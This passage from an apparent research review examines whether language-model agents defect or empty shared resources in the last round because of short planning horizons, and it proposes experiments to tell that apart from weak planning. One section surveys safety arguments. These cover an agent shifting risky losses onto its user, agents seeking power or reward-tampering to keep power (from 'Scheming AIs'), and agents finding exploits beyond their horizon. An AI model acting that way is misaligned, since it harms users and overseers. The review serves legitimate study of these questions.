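Comparing one model at different effort settings removes differences in training. In the public goods table, o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, which contradicts the idea that more reasoning simply produces free-riders. Contributions were also more divided at high effort, with 66% at 15 tokens or more and 30% at 5 or fewer.

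Yet the groups earned less as effort increased. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's income, so the high-effort agents should have averaged about 47.5 tokens a round. They got 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment must account for the difference. Each punishment token costs the group 4 tokens (1 from the punisher and 3 from the target), so the high-effort agents each spent roughly 2.6 punishment tokens per round. By the same calculation, punishment cost each agent about 2 tokens per round at low effort and more than 10 at high effort. More reasoning made these agents contribute more and punish more harshly, and the punishment cost more than the contributions added. However, the high-effort figures come from one run, and another might give quite different results.

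Affonso's games come closer to the test that the prediction requires, because his prompts announced the number of rounds and he ran two models with thinking both off and on. Cooperation hardly changed with thinking on, going from 39.8% to 39.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each figure comes from more than 500 games, and neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Thinking did raise both models' scores for strategic depth, which Affonso based partly on the centipede game, where players take turns choosing to end the game or pass. Under backward induction, the first player should end it at once. A model's strategic reasoning can evidently improve without making it much less cooperative overall.

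Cooperation could still have changed in the last round without moving these averages much. Round 10 is only a tenth of the average, so a 20-point drop in Gemini's cooperation in that round alone would lower its average by the 2 points that Affonso reports. His table of round-by-round rates omits both pairs. According to a chart caption, Haiku with thinking cooperated more than 55% of the time through round 9 and less in round 10, but this is inconsistent with its 39.3% average, since nine rounds above 55% would bring the average to at least 49.5%.

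The two Gemini settings differ more clearly in how often they cooperate after a partner defects. Gemini cooperated after 11.1% of its partners' defections with thinking off and 6.6% with it on. For Haiku, the figures were 5.1% and 3.7%. Forgiving less often is a change in ordinary play that could lower cooperation in any round.

Affonso's third pair, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, are separately trained models, and R1, the reasoning model, cooperated more (36.6% compared with 31.0%). But R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma and public goods game. A reasoning model's cooperation rate in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another.

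The best evidence on depletion from comparing the same model at different levels of reasoning effort is the energy study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which higher effort clearly helped one of three models. Comparisons between different models do not show a benefit from reasoning either. Borah tested eleven models in SovSim, the shared-pool game with twelve announced months. When all agents had equal power, only groups of the reasoning model o4-mini exhausted the pool early.

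That failure makes o4-mini a good model for testing both halves of the prediction in one game. An experimenter could run it in SovSim at low and high reasoning effort and record the harvest in every month. If its groups emptied the pool early at low effort, but preserved it until month 12 and then took everything at high effort, better planning would have replaced early depletion with last-round defection.

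## Telling harm caused by a short horizon from weak planning

An agent that plans only to a fixed date has no reason of its own to preserve what others will need afterwards, so better planning would not prevent the harm that its short horizon causes. A capable agent may exploit a partner in the last round or exhaust a shared stock, as GPT-4o did when playing the king in month 12 of SovSim.

### Whether short horizons make AI systems dangerous or safe

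Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument about AI systems in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. They consider an agent that works for a human and has to stop when its budget runs out. If the agent manages a company's money and the company goes bankrupt, the agent merely stops collecting rewards, while the human may still owe the debts. The agent therefore ignores any loss beyond its remaining budget. They call this limited liability.

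In their example, an AI assistant has one answer left to give and 10 points of user satisfaction. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20. An extreme answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 points and a 5% chance of losing 100. Counting the full losses, the moderate answer gains 7 points on average and the extreme one 4.5. But the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has, so for the assistant the moderate answer gains 8 points on average and the extreme one 9, and it chooses the extreme answer. If it had 100 points, it could lose the full 100, so it would choose the moderate answer.

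The assistant's arithmetic is correct, and the harm comes from a loss that only the user bears. The example concerns an ideal planner, so it isn't evidence of how language models behave. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also point out that a budget can make an agent too cautious, because running out would end its future rewards.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* raises a related worry about agreements. People sometimes keep a promise even after the other side "can benefit you no further", and the essay expresses doubt that an AI would share the emotions behind this. A partner in the last round of a repeated game can likewise provide no further benefit.

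Other researchers see short horizons as a safety measure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that keeps acting indefinitely but looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. It never builds capabilities that would be useful only after those steps, which makes it easier to oversee. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that imitates a human and gives no weight to the future, so it would never do a worse job now to make its later work easier.

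Long horizons carry risks too. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) speculates that ideal planners who value the future almost as much as the present tend to seek nearly all available resources. Short-sighted agents are more likely to give up power once they have finished using it, according to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In an essay on whether humans could lose control of AI, Barak and Edelman distinguish systems with only short-term goals from long-term planners and stress that humans will have their own AI tools.

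The two sides mostly have different harms in mind. A short horizon makes building up power pointless, because that takes a long investment. But it also removes the main selfish reason not to empty a lake, which takes only one move.

The effect of a short horizon also depends on whether it is a fixed date or moves forward with the agent. If one agent manages the doubling stock of 100 units described at the start and has a fixed end date, its best plan is to take 50 units each round and all 100 in the last round. If its horizon always covers only the current round and the next, it plans to take 50 now and 100 next. But it makes a new plan each round, which again starts with taking 50, so it never empties the stock. The agent in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* has a moving horizon like this, while an announced last round is a fixed date.

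An overseer can also make up for an agent's lack of concern for the future. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to optimize only over a short horizon, with approval from an overseer who considers later consequences. An overseer who wanted the lake to last would disapprove of emptying it, which would give the agent an immediate reason to leave fish. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) supports this kind of training but warns that a naive version could produce agents that cannot plan far ahead, which would make them less useful.

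A short training horizon does not guarantee safety. *MONA* acknowledges that an agent can still find an exploit that takes longer than its horizon if the preparation happens to earn reward early. *Scheming AIs* (2023) warns that anyone who relies on a time limit has to make sure it holds. For example, a model might care about the reward for a short task in a way that makes it want the stored record of that reward never to be edited, which would give it a reason to keep power indefinitely.

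### Four explanations and what each predicts

A harmful last move could come from a competent plan that stops at the horizon, or from weak planning. It could also be a default response, or a reaction to a round number such as 10, regardless of how many rounds remain. Or the agent may have obeyed a prompt that gave it a selfish goal.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if the experimenter changes a ten-round game in which the harm occurred. The row on pivotal contributions applies to games in which a group must reach a target and one member's contribution decides whether the group succeeds.

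| Change | Competent plan that stops at the horizon | Weak planning | Default response or reaction to the round number | Obedience to a selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last round moves from 10 to 15 | Harm moves to round 15 | No reliable move to round 15 | Harm stays in every round, or in round 10 | Harm moves to round 15 if the agent plans well |
| The end is hidden, but another round is likely | Last-round harm disappears | Little change | Little change while round numbers are visible | Last-round harm disappears if the agent plans well |
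| The agent earns more from stock left over than from taking it | It leaves the stock | It may still take the stock, at its own expense | No change | It leaves the stock if the payment serves its goal |
| Its contribution becomes pivotal | It contributes if its share of the gain exceeds the cost | It may miss the opportunity | No change | It contributes if that serves its goal |
| The prompt no longer sets a selfish goal | Harm remains | Harm remains | Harm remains | Harm falls or disappears |

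Only the last change distinguishes obedience from a competent plan of the agent's own, because an obedient agent may also plan well. If the agent is obeying a selfish goal in its prompt, the experimenter can remove that goal by editing the prompt. Such edits can change behavior a lot, as when one sentence added by Pal and colleagues ended Claude Sonnet 4's cooperation.

The new wording must not change the payoffs. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable pair of prompts for a game in which agents vote for A or B and survival depends on how many choose each. One prompt emphasizes individual survival and the other collective survival, but the two are logically equivalent, so the incentives cannot explain any difference in how a model votes under them.

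Asking an agent for its plan is useful alongside these changes but cannot replace them. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which studies a game with a group target, cites earlier findings that models can hold a correct belief or plan and then act against it.

The table omits gradual declines in cooperation because they are weak evidence about planning. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a conditional cooperator, a simple program that responds to what others gave and not to how many rounds remain. Its contributions in a public goods game fell from 48% to 7% of its endowment, much like people's contributions. Of eleven language models in the same game, only one reduced its contributions. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, and three contributed exactly the same amount, which could be a default response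 or steady reciprocity.

### Checking that the agent understood the game

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) developed a comprehension test for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and gave it to Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. The questions covered the rules (such as the lowest payoff in a round), the record of play (such as a player's move in round 5) and running totals. The models took the test after every round of three 100-round games against an opponent that moved at random. They answered most types of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time.

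An earlier version of the prompt left out the players' total points, so Llama 2 had to add them up from the record, and it did much worse on questions about totals. Fontana and colleagues added the totals to the prompt, which improved its answers. The low score had reflected trouble with arithmetic, which could also cause a model to misjudge a plan it would otherwise have followed.

The test covers the current round number but not the number of rounds left, so a model could answer everything correctly and still overlook the last round. An endgame experiment needs further questions, such as whether another round will follow and whether the partner can respond to the current move. For a shared stock, the experimenter can ask how much will be left after a given harvest, as Piatti et al. and Borah did. These questions are best asked in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking about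 the last round may prompt the model to notice it.

The experimenter's program needs checking too. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) reports that, in one of its games, a message promised both players a point for an accurate prediction, but the program awarded points to only one of them, so a model that understood the message perfectly would have been wrong about its payoffs.

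Even when a prompt is correct, the results may depend on its incidental details. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) keeps a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and varies how the prompt presents the agent's persona, the instructions and the record of play, with 30 simulations per condition. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) runs a similar audit with four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. If a model stopped defecting in the last round because the record was laid out differently, its earlier defection would be poor evidence of a stable plan.

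### Recalled answers and favorite letters

Textbooks discuss the prisoner's dilemma at length, so a model might defect in the last round because it remembers the standard answer. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts that never named the game or mentioned prison, and called the options "blue" and "yellow". Such wording makes recall less likely but cannot rule it out, since the models Affonso tested wrote about defecting even though their options were neutral letters.

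Another approach is to test directly whether the model recognizes the game. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) checks whether models identify a coordination game from its description and predict that the group will settle on one answer. An experimenter could ask similar questions about a game with a known last round. A stronger test would use payoffs that make the standard answer wrong. If the agent earns more by leaving the shared resource than by taking it, a model that still empties it in the last round has followed a habit or made a mistake.

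Neutral labels can also introduce bias. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models preferred the same letter even when the order of options A and B was swapped. The experimenter should therefore vary which letter stands for the harmful action from one game to the next, but keep it the same within a game so that the record of play stays readable.

### An opponent with a known strategy

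An agent that understands the rules still has to guess what its partner will do, and a wrong guess can look like bad planning. Duffy and colleagues removed this guesswork by having people play against a computer that they knew used grim trigger. Concern for the opponent's earnings was also unlikely to affect people's choices. The single best plan was to cooperate throughout if the chance of another round was above 0.5 and to defect throughout if it was below.

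People responded to the horizon but rarely followed the best plan. Among students in the main laboratory group, cooperation in the first round rose from 10% when the chance of another round was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7. Yet only 2% made the best choice in every round of every game, and only 5% made it at least 95% of the time. The students knew the opponent's strategy, so the rest cannot have gone wrong simply because they misjudged a human partner.

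Duffy and colleagues also gave their subjects a short reasoning test and measured their patience. After a defection had made the computer stop cooperating for good, people with higher test scores less often went back to cooperating. Only among people with lower scores were the more patient ones more likely to cooperate in the first round. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people who understand the problem less well rely more on habits from outside the laboratory. If the same is true of language models, an agent that plans badly will tend to follow its defaults instead of responding to the horizon.

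The design would suit language models that know how many rounds they will play. With ten announced rounds against grim trigger, a competent planner would defect only in round 10. With 15 rounds, it would wait until round 15.

But defecting against a computer hurts nobody, so it shows only that the agent can plan. A second version could keep the grim-trigger rule but tell the agent that a person receives the opponent's points. An agent that defects in the last round of both versions is willing to leave the person with fewer points. If it defects only against the computer, it has noticed the opportunity but spares the person.

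Fixing the opponent's strategy without telling the model is not enough to isolate the effect of a short horizon, because the model may change its play as it infers the strategy. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tests a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model against five fixed strategies that the prompt does not disclose. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers estimate which opponent it believes it faces and how likely it is to defect. In one example, from round 14, the model's probability of defecting rises sharply once it has concluded that its opponent always cooperates. If round 14 had been the last, this rise could have been mistaken for planning around the end of the game.

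### A stock that someone else will inherit

Researchers can test for harm caused by a short horizon by giving agents a shared resource with an announced last round and, in some runs, a successor group that inherits what is left. It is best to start with one agent that controls the whole stock, because an agent in a group may take everything only because it expects the others to.

This example uses the same stock of 100 units and twelve announced rounds. The prompt describes the points neutrally and does not tell the agent to maximize its own. The agent can collect at most 650 points, and only by emptying the stock in the last round. In the runs with successors, the prompt adds that whatever remains will double once more, up to 100, and then pass to another player for twelve rounds. If the first agent leaves 50 units, it gives up 50 points, or about 8% of its maximum, and the successor can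 earn 650 points instead of none.

The test also needs two control conditions. Mentioning a successor might suggest that the experimenter wants the agent to conserve, so in one control the successor starts with a fresh stock of 100 whatever the agent does. In the other, there is no successor, but the agent earns 2 points for each unit left at the end. It can then reach 750 points by leaving the full stock untouched in round 12.

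The table gives the expected harvest in round 12 for three agents that have taken 50 units in every earlier round.

| Agent | Nobody follows | Successor inherits the stock | Successor gets a fresh stock | Agent is paid for what it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans well, gives no weight to what comes after | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Plans well, cares about the successor | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Takes 50 by default | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

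If a short horizon caused the harm, the agent's behavior would match the top row of the table, and the agent could also state correctly what its successor would lose. The final harvest should move to round 16 when the game has sixteen rounds, and disappear when the end is hidden and another round is likely. A weak planner would often damage the stock before round 12, or fail to leave it intact when rewarded for doing so. An agent that emptied the inherited stock only when told to maximize its own points would be following the prompt.

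The default agent leaves 50 units when another player comes next, and would leave the same amount if no one did. The condition without a successor is therefore essential, because without it the agent would look considerate.

People change their behavior when someone will inherit the result. Spiller and Bolle (2016), in *Inter-Generational Thoughtfulness in a Dynamic Public Good Experiment*, had groups of four play 15 periods, choosing between a green investment and a more profitable "brown" one that added to a stock of pollution. The groups cooperated more when a group in a later session would inherit their final pollution. *When money is not enough* (2026), which reports two preregistered experiments with about 2,260 people in total, also finds that it matters whether people know that a future generation depends on their decisions.

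Groups can still exhaust a resource that later groups need. In Fischer, Irlenbusch and Sadrieh's *An intergenerational common pool resource experiment* (2004), each generation's stock depended on how much earlier ones had taken. *Cooperating with the future*, by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, made the conflict starker by letting each group either exhaust a resource, which paid its own members the most, or leave some for the next group. People passed the resource on only when majority rule restrained those who wanted to take too much. A group's failure to provide for its successors is therefore weak evidence of how its typical member would act, which is another reason to test agents alone first.

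Researchers do not appear to have published a successor experiment with language models. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) has some features of one. Four agents draw on a common stock of materials for eight announced periods, and no group follows them. Each can request up to 36 units per period and always receives the full amount. The agents would be removed if the stock stayed at zero, but under the printed rules even an empty stock regains 10% of its capacity of 300, so this apparently can never happen. If the program follows those rules, an agent could request 36 units every time without leaving anyone worse off, and high requests would not be evidence of weak planning or harm.

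*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, by Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, comes closest to separating the explanations. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played short games with a partner whose rule the prompt disclosed. In the resource game, the prompt also told them how their choices would change the stock. The program reported these changes as an environmental outcome and did not pay for them directly, though a smaller stock could also lower what the players earned from later harvests. The researchers then estimated what each model valued and how well it planned, using this formula for the probability of each of eleven possible actions:

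P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(full) + ω × P(one)] + ε/11

P(full) is the probability that an agent considering all remaining rounds would choose the action, and P(one) is the probability that an agent considering only the current round would choose it. ω is the share of one-round planning, and ε is the chance of a random choice. Both probabilities depend on how much the agent values its own earnings, its partner's earnings, equality and the environment, and P(full) also includes a discount factor.

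When not told what to value, all three models placed almost no value on the stock for its own sake in the resource game. In separate one-off choices, the same models had valued the environment highly and their partner's earnings about as much as their own. Across the three kinds of game in the study, they earned more for themselves in the last round than those one-off choices predicted. Weak multi-round planning cannot explain that gap, because there were no later rounds to plan for. A short horizon would produce this pattern, but nobody inherited the stock, and the models also favored their own earnings in earlier rounds.

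Changing the goal did not fully change the models' behavior either. When the prompt told them to value only the environment, their estimated weight on it averaged 0.42 out of 1 in the resource game, compared with 0.99 in a game about preventing a collective loss. The instruction may have been harder for the models to apply to a shared resource, or the formula may describe their play less well in the resource game.

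Abels and colleagues caution that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. When the discount factor is zero, P(full) and P(one) are identical, so the formula cannot distinguish an agent that disregards the future from one that fails to look ahead. The researchers also initially assumed that long-range planning was more likely, then updated that estimate from the data. When the choices fit both explanations, the method therefore tends to attribute them to the model's preferences rather than its planning.
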